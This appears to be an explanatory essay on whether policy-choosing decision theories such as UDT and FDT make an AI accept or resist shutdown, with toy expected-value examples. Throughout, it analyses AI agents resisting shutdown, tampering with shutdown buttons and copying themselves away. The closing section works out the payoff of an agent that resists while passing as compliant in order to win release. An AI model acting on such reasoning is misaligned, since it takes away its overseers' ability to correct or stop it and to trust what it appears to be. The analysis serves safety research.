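# Whether choosing policies across counterfactual branches makes an AI accept or resist shutdown

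## Choosing policies and the problem of shutdown

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. On the usual view, the agent picks the act with the best prospects given its current situation. A smaller group of theorists, many of them working on artificial intelligence, would have the agent settle on one rule for all the situations it could meet and follow that rule in whichever one it does meet. The rule has to cover shutdown, so anyone who may need to switch off an artificial agent has reason to care whether it chooses act by act or follows such a rule.

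Suppose an agent runs a hospital stockroom, and the staff may or may not ask it to shut down on Tuesday. The agent follows a rule that covers both cases. If no request comes, it keeps the shelves filled and leaves the shutdown mechanism alone. If a request comes, it saves the records and stops. The request comes, and the agent complies. The rule had already determined both this response and what the agent would have done without a request, so anyone who read it on Monday could have predicted both. A different rule might have had the agent copy itself to a machine outside the building before any request came, then keep running there after the request arrived.

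A *policy* is a rule, like this one, that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might observe. A *branch* is a possible course of events that the policy covers, so the stockroom policy covers a branch with a shutdown request and a branch without one. The agent's *counterfactual self* is the same agent following the same policy in a branch other than the actual one. When the request comes on Tuesday, the counterfactual self is the agent that would have gone on filling shelves. A judgement is *ex ante* if it is made from Monday's standpoint, before the agent learns which branch it is in, and *ex post* if it is made with the request already on the screen. Under an accepting policy, the agent complies with a shutdown request. Under a resisting policy, it tries to defeat the request, either on the day or by preparing for it. The agent's *overseers* are the people able to build, release,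 correct or shut it down.

Act-by-act choice means choosing each act for its expected results, given everything the agent has observed so far. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note that this very often leads to the same conduct as choosing a policy. Where the two differ, they add, the policy-chooser does better, because a policy can always include the same response to each observation that act-by-act choice would give, while an act-by-act chooser cannot follow every policy. This is true when the two are compared before the agent observes anything, but the comparison can look quite different afterward.

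### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a perfectly honest being called Omega that can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives a person $10,000, but only if that person would have paid $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, Omega explains all this and asks for the $100. In Nesov's scenario the coin has landed tails, and the person must decide whether to pay.

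Somebody who chooses act by act will keep the money. Paying costs 100, refusing costs nothing, and neither changes anything else, since the coin has landed and the $10,000 belonged to heads. Somebody who chooses a policy does the sum as it stood before the toss:

- Pay if asked: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950
- Refuse if asked: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

So paying is much the better policy when judged from before the toss, but the person who pays on tails only loses. Nesov rules out the obvious ways of softening this conflict. The person hears of the game only after the toss, so no contract signed in advance can force the payment. The deal is a one-off, so paying can't build a reputation. In a postscript, he stipulates that the coin gives the same result in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so hardly any copy of the payer collects the prize elsewhere.

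The 4,950 is an average over two branches, so nobody ever receives it. An agent calculates this average only by continuing to give heads a weight of one half after learning that the coin did not land heads. People disagree about whether a rational agent would do that, but not about the arithmetic, which depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss.

One assumption is that Omega can tell payers from refusers. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*. On heads, a payer then collects with probability *q*, and a refuser collects by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. The policy of paying beats the policy of refusing by 5,000 × (2*q* − 1) − 50, which is positive once *q* exceeds 0.505. Because the prize is so much larger than the payment, a predictor only slightly better than chance is good enough. If Omega guesses at random, however, paying loses 50 on average, even when judged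 before the coin is tossed. The case for paying therefore depends entirely on a link between what the agent would do in one branch and how others treat it in another.

The other assumption concerns the prior, the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything. A reader commenting on Nesov's post proposed a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent might have met either, with probability *p* of meeting No-mega. With Nesov's stakes, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. An agent that chooses its policy from the prior must keep using its original value of *p*, whatever that is, even after Omega turns up, because it doesn't let observations change the weight it gives each possibility.

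### Updateless and functional decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the standard theory under which an agent refuses to pay Omega. A CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. The usual formal version, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows leading into the agent's act, sets the act to each option in turn and calculates the effects. Paying Omega has no effect except the loss of $100. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out the awkward consequence that the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. The agent's verdict changes even though its preferences stay the same.

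Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the flip by having the agent choose the policy that is best by its prior probabilities and keep to it after observing which branch is actual. The theory goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), which appeared five months after Nesov's puzzle and, according to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, did not yet use the name. Dai starts with an AI that has access to its own source code *S*, receives an input *X* consisting of all its memories and sense data, and must return an output *Y*. He proposes that the AI consider what would follow if *S* returned *Y*, rather than some other output, on input *X*. He treats the physical universe as a program that contains *S*, possibly running in more than one place. If Omega predicts the agent by working out what *S* would return, then the output of *S* determines both what the agent does when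 Omega asks and what Omega predicts.

The agent in Dai's scheme never explicitly updates its probabilities, so when it receives *X*, it does not set the probabilities of worlds that conflict with *X* to zero. It may ignore a world in which its output makes no difference, but its output does matter in the world where Omega pays out, because a prediction of that output runs there too. That world therefore stays in the sum at its original weight. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a later post, says that learning the coin fell tails does not change the calculation.

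An agent that chooses this way still responds to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Balls are drawn one at a time without replacement, and the AI states the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score gives one half at first and four ninths after a red ball, the same as ordinary updating. A policy can make the agent's actions depend on its observations in any amount of detail, but those observations don't change the standpoint from which the agent rates policies.

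In Dai's original version, the agent picked an output only for the input it had received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out a later form that is closer to policy choice in the ordinary sense. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes the expected utility EU(*f*) of every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and stores the best one, *f*\*. When an input *X* arrives, it returns *f*\*(*X*) without further calculation. For the stockroom agent, *X* would be the shutdown request, and *f*\*(*X*) would be the reply it had already stored.

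Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches much the same conclusion from a different starting point. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The agent chooses as if it were setting that output wherever its decision procedure is run or predicted. Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The two are in separate rooms and cannot affect each other, so a CDT agent defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. Its twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent cooperates because it reasons that its twin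 is running the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion, so they will get either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the twins *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators give the same answer to the same sum because both answers depend on the same function, though neither causes the other. Their colours are not linked in this way, even if they match, because painting one calculator green would not change the other. A predictor who models the agent accurately is like the second calculator. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents the same theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that academic decision theorists generally do not take it very seriously.

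How are UDT, FDT and CDT related? The clearest account comes from MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They treat FDT as CDT with two alterations. A CDT agent picks the act *d* that maximises

E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *observations*],

where *U* is utility and "do" marks an intervention on the act *D*. An FDT agent picks the decision rule *d̃*, which with a single decision amounts to a policy, that maximises

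E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)].

The formula no longer includes the observations, and the agent intervenes on the rule instead of the act. These two changes make the decision updateless. The remaining change is in the model behind the formula, so the formula doesn't show it. In this model, setting the rule changes every instance of the procedure, including a twin's, whereas in a physical model it would change only the agent's own.

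MacDermott and colleagues test each of the two alterations separately, using the twin's dilemma and a puzzle called transparent Newcomb. In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees two open boxes, one with $1,000 and one with $1,000,000, and may take both. But a predictor who is right 99% of the time put in the million only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the thousand.

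| Theory | Takes its observations as given? | What the choice affects | Transparent Newcomb | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | Physical effects of the act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Updateless CDT | No | Physical effects of the policy | Takes only the million | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Yes | All instances of the procedure | Takes both boxes | Cooperates |
| FDT | No | All instances of the procedure | Takes only the million | Cooperates |

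Ignoring observations when choosing a policy is enough to change what the agent does when it faces the open boxes, and proponents calculate that this raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. *On Functional Decision Theory*, however, argues that taking both boxes is rational even though those who do so mostly end up poorer. Changing how the agent treats its twin requires the wider, logical notion of dependence. For shutdown, this suggests that much of the debate needs no unusual view of causation. If overseers learn an agent's policy by testing it or reading its code, the policy physically affects what they do, and an updateless CDT agent would take that into account. Logical dependence matters when copies or simulations of the agent are also deciding.

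Transparent Newcomb also differs from counterfactual mugging in a way that matters a good deal for an agent facing shutdown. An agent that leaves the thousand in transparent Newcomb gets the million, so its policy is rewarded in the same branch where it makes the sacrifice. In counterfactual mugging, Nesov's puzzle, the agent that pays gets nothing, and only its counterfactual self gains. Someone could be willing to leave the thousand and still refuse to pay Omega.

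The main idea of both UDT and FDT is that the agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, without having had to make the commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write as though the agent selects one output for its present observation, but they mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, which brings FDT very close to UDT. It is hard to say how close because, as MacDermott and colleagues remark, nobody has formally defined either theory, though the notions of dependence that the theories' inventors had in mind seem to be the same. Both theories still need an account of what would be true if a function had an output that it logically cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list as an open problem how to combine UDT with uncertainty about logical facts.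 For now, claims about what a UDT or FDT agent would do under threat of shutdown apply only to toy cases, in which whoever describes the case also stipulates what depends on what.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem predates most attempts to connect it with policy choice. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, keeps safety measures working, and preserves their ability to correct it and any new agents it builds. The paper studies shutdown as a small case of this problem. The agent has a button that stops it, and the programmers have written a utility function *U*<sub>N</sub> for its normal work, which may contain mistakes. They want an overall utility function *U* that gives the agent reason to shut down when they press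 the button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. *U* should also favour building other agents only insofar as those agents obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue *U*<sub>N</sub>. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all these requirements.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces the task to three conditions. The agent should

1. shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button,
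2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

This asks for less than corrigibility, since it does not require the agent to repair the button or to let people modify the agent. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, because an agent that does nothing satisfies the other two.

Some systems pose no shutdown problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. It doesn't know that people could turn it off and has no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. But an agent that has a goal, knows about the shutdown button and can interfere with it may resist if it recognizes that staying on would help it achieve that goal. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The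 agent could have this reason to resist without fearing death or valuing its own existence.

Suppose an agent's utility function assigns 100 to the work it will do if it keeps running, and 0 to being shut down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the programmers will press it with probability 10%, so the agent expects 90. Disabling the button would reduce the value of its work to 99 and the probability of shutdown to 1%, so the agent would expect 0.99 × 99, or about 98. The agent therefore expects about 8 more if it disables the button, whether its work is making coffee or researching cancer.

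Soares and colleagues stress that an agent maximising *U* may know that its programmers gave it *U* by mistake and meant to give it another function. It still uses *U* to judge a switch to that function, and the switch usually rates badly. The same reasoning applies to correction as well as shutdown, and it can give the agent a motive to deceive its programmers about what it is maximising.

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded for shutting down has a reason to prevent the button press if the reward is too low, and a reason to cause one if it is too high. In the example above, tampering stops being worthwhile only when shutdown is worth more than 89 to the agent, nearly the full value of the work it would lose. If the agent could also spend 1 unit to raise the probability of a press to 90%, it would have reason to do so once shutdown was worth slightly more than 100. It might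 then behave alarmingly on purpose so that somebody presses the button.

Sources differ on how general the argument is. Soares and colleagues say that almost any utility function gives an agent an incentive to prevent its shutdown. Thornley says that many goals do, and proves three theorems about when such incentives turn into action. Thornley's more cautious wording seems right, because an agent that has finished its task loses nothing by stopping, and one that expects its continued running to damage its goal would rather stop. These are exceptions, however, and an overseer who did not know the agent's goal would be unwise to count on one.

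In the formal model of Soares and colleagues, the agent chooses one action at a time. It acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes the best final action given that observation. An agent that chose policies would select the early action and a final action for each observation together, before acting. The model also makes the probability of a press depend only on the early action, not on how the agent would respond to a press. In Omega's game, by contrast, what happens on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

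## The view that policy choice changes nothing by itself

If paying Omega on tails had no bearing on what happens on heads, nobody would have a reason to pay, whichever decision theory they followed. An ordinary shutdown may well have no such link between branches. If the hospital switches off its stockroom agent because the budget has run out, it isn't also rewarding the agent in another branch for being willing to stop. An agent that chooses policies would then resist shutdown whenever an agent that chooses each act separately would, and for the same reason.

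Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, made the general argument behind this view in 2022. He was writing about whether an AI that wanted only paperclips would leave anything for humanity, but the argument also applies to shutdown. He said that FDT agents only maximise their own utility. An FDT agent cooperates with its twin because it gets more of what it wants that way, and it would defect if that got it more. Soares thought people had come to see FDT agents as friendly by disposition because FDT's best-known results are cooperative.

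Soares illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. The original problem is like the transparent version except that the agent cannot see whether the million is in its box, and an FDT agent leaves the thousand here as well. In Soares's variant, another being fills both boxes whatever the agent is going to do, so the FDT agent takes both. The predictor in the original problem can be very poor, but what it does must depend on the agent's choice enough to make leaving the thousand better. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, leaving the thousand is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) + 1,000, so leaving it is better once *q* exceeds 50.05%, the threshold Soares gives.

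He also imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The FDT agent defects, since the rock will "cooperate" regardless. But Soares adds that the agent would cooperate even with a rock if it expected a tenth of its opponents to be rocks and the rest to cooperate only with agents that cooperate both with them and with rocks. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its opponent gets 0. With these payoffs, always cooperating earns 2 on average, while always defecting earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. If rocks made up more than half the opponents, always defecting would be better. The agent is responding to how the other opponents treat agents that exploit rocks, and has no regard for the rocks themselves in either case.

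Soares and Fallenstein take an agent's preferences as given, expressed as a utility function, and ask which decision best satisfies them. The *U* in the formula for FDT is the same *U* as in the formula for CDT. It could represent full hospital shelves or paperclips, and the procedure would be the same. Since the procedure doesn't refer to overseers, any reason to defer to them has to come from the agent's goal and beliefs, or from how other people respond to its policy.

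### Shutdown without links between branches

Suppose that running is worth 100 to an agent and shutdown is worth 0. The overseers will ask it to shut down with probability 0.3, and if they do, resisting is worth *r* to it. The value *r* already allows for the costs of resisting and the chance of failure. If resistance works 85% of the time and costs 5, for instance, *r* is 0.85 × 100 − 5 = 80. Judged before the agent knows whether a request will come, the two policies are worth:

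- Accept: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- Resist: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × *r* = 70 + 0.3*r*

The policy-chooser therefore resists exactly when *r* is positive. So does the act-by-act chooser, which waits for the request and then compares *r* with 0. If *r* is 80, resisting looks better by 80 to the act-by-act chooser but by 24 to the policy-chooser, which multiplies *r* by the request's prior probability of 0.3. This makes the advantage smaller but can't change its sign.

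The same holds for any number of branches. Write P(*b*) for the prior probability of branch *b*, π(*b*) for what policy π does there, and *u*(*b*, π(*b*)) for the resulting utility. If no branch's probability or payoff depends on what the policy does in another, the policy is worth

V(π) = Σ P(*b*) × *u*(*b*, π(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the branches. Each act appears in only one term, so the agent gets the largest total by choosing the best act in each branch separately, which is what an act-by-act chooser does on arriving there. The one loose end is a branch with a prior probability of zero. Nothing the policy does there affects the total, so an agent that had been certain nobody would ever ask it to shut down could have any response at all stored for the request. That would be a defect in its prior, and no reason to expect it to comply.

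This result fits what *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) observes more broadly. CDT, FDT and evidential decision theory (which picks the act that would be the best news) usually give the same advice and tend to disagree only in niche cases. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the three theories agree when events correlate with the agent's act only because the act causes them, and disagree when people act on predictions of one another's decisions.

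### How much dependence would change the answer

An AI's relationship with its overseers could easily be one of the niche cases. Soares and Fallenstein point out that programmers may know an agent's inner workings intimately. In their example, the programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether the agent will cooperate, so it faces something like Newcomb's problem even though some predictions are wrong.

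To add this to the example, suppose the overseers may give the agent wider access to the hospital's systems, which is worth an extra *G* to it in the branch without a shutdown request. They do so with probability *a* if its policy is to accept shutdown and with probability *b* if its policy is to resist. The *sensitivity* of their conduct, *s*, is the difference *a* − *b*. With *p* for the probability of a request, the policies are now worth:

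- Accept: (1 − *p*) × (100 + *aG*)
- Resist: (1 − *p*) × (100 + *bG*) + *pr*

Subtracting one from the other shows that accepting is the better policy when

(1 − *p*)*sG* > *pr*.

The left side is the agent's expected gain in one branch from being the kind of agent that accepts, and the right side is its expected loss in the other. If *s* is zero, the left side is also zero and the earlier result holds.

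Let *p* be 0.3, *r* be 80 and *G* be 50. Accepting is then better only if 35*s* is more than 24, so *s* must exceed about 0.69. If the overseers give wider access to exactly those agents they expect to accept, and their predictions are right with probability *q*, then *s* equals 2*q* − 1 and the overseers must be right more than about 84% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein suppose 90% accuracy, which would be enough. Accepting would then be worth 101.5 and resisting 97.5, so a UDT agent would comply. An agent that chooses act by act would still resist, because when the request arrives it compares 80 with 0.

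The required accuracy is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because the prize there is a thousand times what the agent gives up, whereas here the agent gives up 80 to gain 50. The probability of a request matters just as much. If *p* were 0.1, a sensitivity of about 0.18 would be enough, but once *p* passes about 0.38, even perfect prediction isn't enough. So an agent that expects overseers to ask it to shut down often is the hardest to persuade this way. The inequality also assumes that *p* is the same under both policies. If overseers stopped asking agents that were sure to resist, resisting would look better than it does here.

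Estimating *s* from correlations alone would be a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why with the smoking lesion puzzle, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes, because refraining would not remove the lesion, and the lesion doesn't contain a model of anybody's decision. Similarly, agents from one manufacturer might tend to resist shutdown, and hospitals might give that manufacturer's products less access because the products' security certificates are out of date. Resisting would then correlate with less access, but an agent couldn't gain access by changing its policy, so *s* would be zero in the inequality.

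Being willing to shut down would also gain an agent nothing if overseers cared about how it reasons rather than what it would do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a "mind police" case in which Omega destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. If overseers shut down every FDT agent they found, no FDT agent could save itself by being willing to shut down.

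Soares doubts that humans could make their conduct depend on an advanced AI's policy to any useful degree, since they would mostly be guessing about code they did not understand, so he expects little from bargains with a confined AI or rewards from other branches. That is a judgement about the size of *s*, and it might be wrong for a system that its overseers can test thoroughly. It is much harder to dispute his claim about the decision theories themselves, which is that a UDT or FDT agent that accepts a shutdown it would otherwise resist does so because somebody has given it a reason, by its own goals, to accept.

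### Thornley's theorems and agents that choose policies

Besides resisting after a shutdown request, the agent could also tamper with the shutdown button beforehand. Thornley's First Theorem covers this case and doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. The agent has three options. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability *g*. If it tries to prevent a press, the probability falls to *f*, and if it tries to cause one, the probability rises to *h*. A press shuts the agent down immediately; otherwise it carries on. Its choice affects only the probability of a press.

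Thornley proves that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and will reliably try to cause the press if its preference runs the other way. In less formal terms, the conditions are these:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
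- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and a correspondingly lower chance of Y, to the reverse.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: it doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects it is indifferent between.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
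- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would choose at the next step in each state it might reach, and uses those predictions to work out what each present act would lead to.

The proof starts with Backward Induction, which lets the agent treat each option as a gamble between carrying on and being shut down. Since the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself, the gambles differ only in their odds. By Better Chances, the agent then chooses the option most likely to lead to whichever outcome it prefers.

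The theorem as stated doesn't guarantee anything about a UDT agent, which chooses a whole policy, because such an agent need not satisfy Backward Induction. It selects its early and later acts together, so it has no need to predict the later one before choosing the earlier. Thornley says that an agent violating Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead and could hardly be useful, but a UDT agent thinks about every step in advance.

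The conclusion can still hold without the condition. Thornley doesn't give this extension, but it takes only a few lines if the agent maximises expected utility. A policy here consists of an early act and a plan for what to do if nobody presses the button. Let *x* be the probability of a press after the early act, *S* the value of being shut down and *C* the value of carrying on with the plan. The policy is worth

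*xS* + (1 − *x*)*C* = *C* − *x*(*C* − *S*).

The agent does best with the plan that has the highest *C*, whatever its early act. It then wants *x* as low as possible if *C* is greater than *S*, and as high as possible if *S* is greater. Backward induction gives the same answers. If carrying on is worth 100, shutdown is worth 0, and *f*, *g* and *h* are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9, then preventing a press is worth 95, leaving the button alone 70 and causing a press 10, so both kinds of agent tamper with the button.

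This conclusion can also fail when the overseers' decisions depend on the agent's policy, because that breaks the stipulation that the options affect only the probability of a press. Suppose the overseers can predict tampering perfectly and give the extra access, worth 50, only to agents that won't tamper with the button. Not tampering is then worth 0.7 × 150 = 105, while preventing a press is worth 95, so the UDT agent doesn't tamper. A CDT agent that knew the overseers had already made their decision would still tamper.

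Thornley's other two theorems don't involve Backward Induction. They concern what an agent prefers, so they apply to policy-choosers without any extension. The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts prefers more facts to fewer whenever two possible lives are equally long. Thornley considers short lives with 0 to 5 discoveries and long lives with 0 to 5 discoveries, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. For example, if it were indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, it would have to prefer a long life with 5 to that short life. Thornley (2025) later concludes from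 this theorem and an earlier one that agents will rarely lack a preference about when they are shut down.

Thornley's Third Theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Requiring a sacrifice to tamper therefore may not deter it. For instance, if the fact-finding agent prefers 101 discoveries at the second step to 50 at the first, it will forgo the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, which worries Thornley because an impatient agent isn't much use. A policy-chooser with these preferences will value tampering in the same way, though whether its best policy includes tampering still depends on how overseers respond to agents that tamper.

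### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that results of this kind support the conclusion people often want from them, that a dangerous AI would be hard to switch off. He accepts the First Theorem as mathematics and does not challenge Backward Induction, though he notes that some authors reject it. He objects that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down. The theorem concerns whether an agent would rather carry on, all else being equal, but an agent that would rather carry on could still prefer to stop if asked. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

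He therefore adds an earlier stage to the model, at which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request can matter in two ways. First, it may change the agent's beliefs, because a human who asks, especially emphatically, probably has reason to think something terrible will happen otherwise. An agent that wants to avoid catastrophe may then want to be shut down. This is compatible with all six of Thornley's conditions, since the theorem covers both agents that would rather be shut down and agents that would rather carry on. Thornley would count it as a failure if the agent then caused the button to be pressed. Thorstad drops the requirement that it not do so, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to disaster.

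Tampering with a button after a human has asked the agent to stop is also different from tampering before anyone has said anything. An agent that cares about respecting human wishes won't be indifferent between resisting and complying after the request, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the First Theorem no longer applies to it.

Thornley considered training an agent to dislike tampering and thought it could be at most part of a solution. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and later create a decoy button or talk its overseers out of pressing the real one. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to deter it when an unusually good opportunity arose. Thorstad answers that developers need to train in this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and to ignore pleas to stop. Thornley argues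 that agents may not always do what people want, but Thorstad considers this a much weaker claim and gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but poses no such danger.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how an agent would respond to an emphatic warning of catastrophe. But he addresses a narrower question than Thornley, who is concerned with shutdown in general. That includes the many cases where overseers want to stop an agent that is merely doing its job badly, and where a shutdown request needn't signal disaster. Both of Thorstad's replies also assume an agent that already cares, at least somewhat, about what humans want or about the outcomes they fear.

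In the terms of the earlier example, his replies work by lowering *r*, the value of resisting after the request. Suppose resistance would be free and certain to succeed, but the agent learns from the request that carrying on has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe. If the agent rates the catastrophe at −1,000, *r* is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. The act-by-act chooser complies because −10 is less than 0, the value of accepting. The policy-chooser complies because a resisting policy is worth 67 and an accepting one 70. If the agent sees the catastrophe only as an end to its work and rates it at 0, *r* is 90 and both resist.

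## The case for accepting shutdown in one branch for gains in others

An agent that learns nothing alarming from a shutdown request can still have a reason to accept it, if being willing to stop gains it enough in another branch. Wider access to the hospital's systems was a fairly modest gain of this kind. Overseers also decide whether to release the agent at all, and release is worth much more to it than wider access.

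### Releasing only the agents that would comply

Decision theorists study this kind of bargain through a case called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man with no cash is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her from a cash machine when they arrive. Once in town, he is safe whether or not he pays, so a man who chooses act by act would keep his money. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert. A man whose policy is to pay gets the ride and loses only the fare.

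Soares discussed the case in a comment on Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a forum post about bargaining with a hostile AI. He rejects the common explanation that an agent following a theory like FDT pays because it has committed itself to paying. He says he would pay because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. Another commenter holds that someone already at the machine would do better to keep the money, even though their earlier self had a reason to bind them to pay.

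Neither was writing about shutdown, but the case carries over easily if release plays the part of the lift and compliance the part of the fare. Suppose an agent that overseers never release gets 0. Once released, an agent with the values and probabilities used earlier expects 70 if it accepts shutdown requests and 94 if it resists them. If the overseers release an accepter with probability 0.9 and a resister with probability 0.6, the policies are worth:

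- Accept: 0.9 × 70 = 63
- Resist: 0.6 × 94 = 56.4

So accepting is better. If the resister's chance of release rises to 0.7, resisting is worth 65.8 and becomes the better policy. The two policies break even when that chance is about 0.67, which is a sensitivity of about 0.23. When the overseers could offer only wider access, the sensitivity had to exceed 0.69 for accepting to be better.

The ratio between the two chances of release matters more than the difference. Accepting is better whenever the resister's chance is less than about 74% of the accepter's, so a smaller gap is enough when overseers release very few agents. If the accepter's chance is 0.3 and the resister's is 0.2, accepting is worth 21 and resisting 18.8. The 74% threshold assumes that a shutdown request has a probability of 0.3. It rises to about 92% if the probability is 0.1 and falls to about 56% if it is 0.5.

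These sums are correct only if going unreleased is worth nothing to the agent, which may not be true. If the hospital would install another agent to keep the shelves filled, an agent that cares only about full shelves loses much less when the overseers reject it. If rejection is worth *v*, and the chance of release is 0.9 for an agent that would accept shutdown and 0.6 for one that would resist, then accepting is worth 63 + 0.1*v* and resisting is worth 56.4 + 0.4*v*. Accepting is therefore better only when *v* is below 22.

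The released agent also differs from the hitchhiker. After paying, the hitchhiker is still alive, so he is better off than if the driver had left him. An agent that accepts a shutdown worth 0 is no better off in that branch than if the overseers had never released it. As in counterfactual mugging, it gains only in the other branch, where nobody requests shutdown.

The result changes if the agent has already achieved, say, 40 of the 100 before the request arrives. Accepting is then worth 40 in that branch. Resisting still works 85% of the time and loses 5 either way, so it is worth 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 − 5 = 86. Across both branches, accepting is worth 82 and resisting 95.8 if release is certain. If the chance of release is 0.9 for an agent that accepts and 0.7 for one that resists, accepting is now better, by 73.8 to 67.1, whereas the same chances favoured resisting in the first version.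 The agent that accepts has also gained 40 in the branch it is actually in, so even somebody who would refuse to pay Omega could approve of its policy.

### Whether overseers can tell who would comply

Release gives an agent a reason to accept only if the overseers' choice depends on what that agent would really do. Soares made this argument in 2022 against people who hoped to bargain with an AI in a box. In his example, the AI wants paperclips, and the people who hold the only key to its box want to release it on condition that it later gives them half the universe. They read its code without fully understanding it and guess that there is an even chance it will keep its word. A quarter of the universe in expectation seems better to them than what they would get from the next AI, so they let it out.

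Once the AI has grown powerful, it looks back at the humans' decision to release it. It sees that they would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to betray them, so its willingness to keep the bargain did nothing to get it released. It therefore has no reason to keep the bargain and takes everything. The humans are like the rock in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, because their choice didn't depend on whether the AI would cooperate.

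An AI that would keep its word has a reason to make its mind easy to read. But it has an even stronger reason to appear easy to read while planning to break its word, since that would get it released and also let it keep the half of the universe it had promised to give up. Soares concludes that if people only partly understand a mind, any argument it offers them could also come from a deceiver.

His objection, which was not about shutdown, adds a third policy to the release example: resisting shutdown while passing as an accepter. If the agent passes perfectly, the overseers release it with probability 0.9, and the policy is worth 0.9 × 94 = 84.6, compared with 63 for accepting. Accepting is the best policy only if the deceiver's own chance of release is below about 0.67. An agent skilled enough to avoid detection therefore has no reason to accept, even if the overseers catch clumsier resisters.

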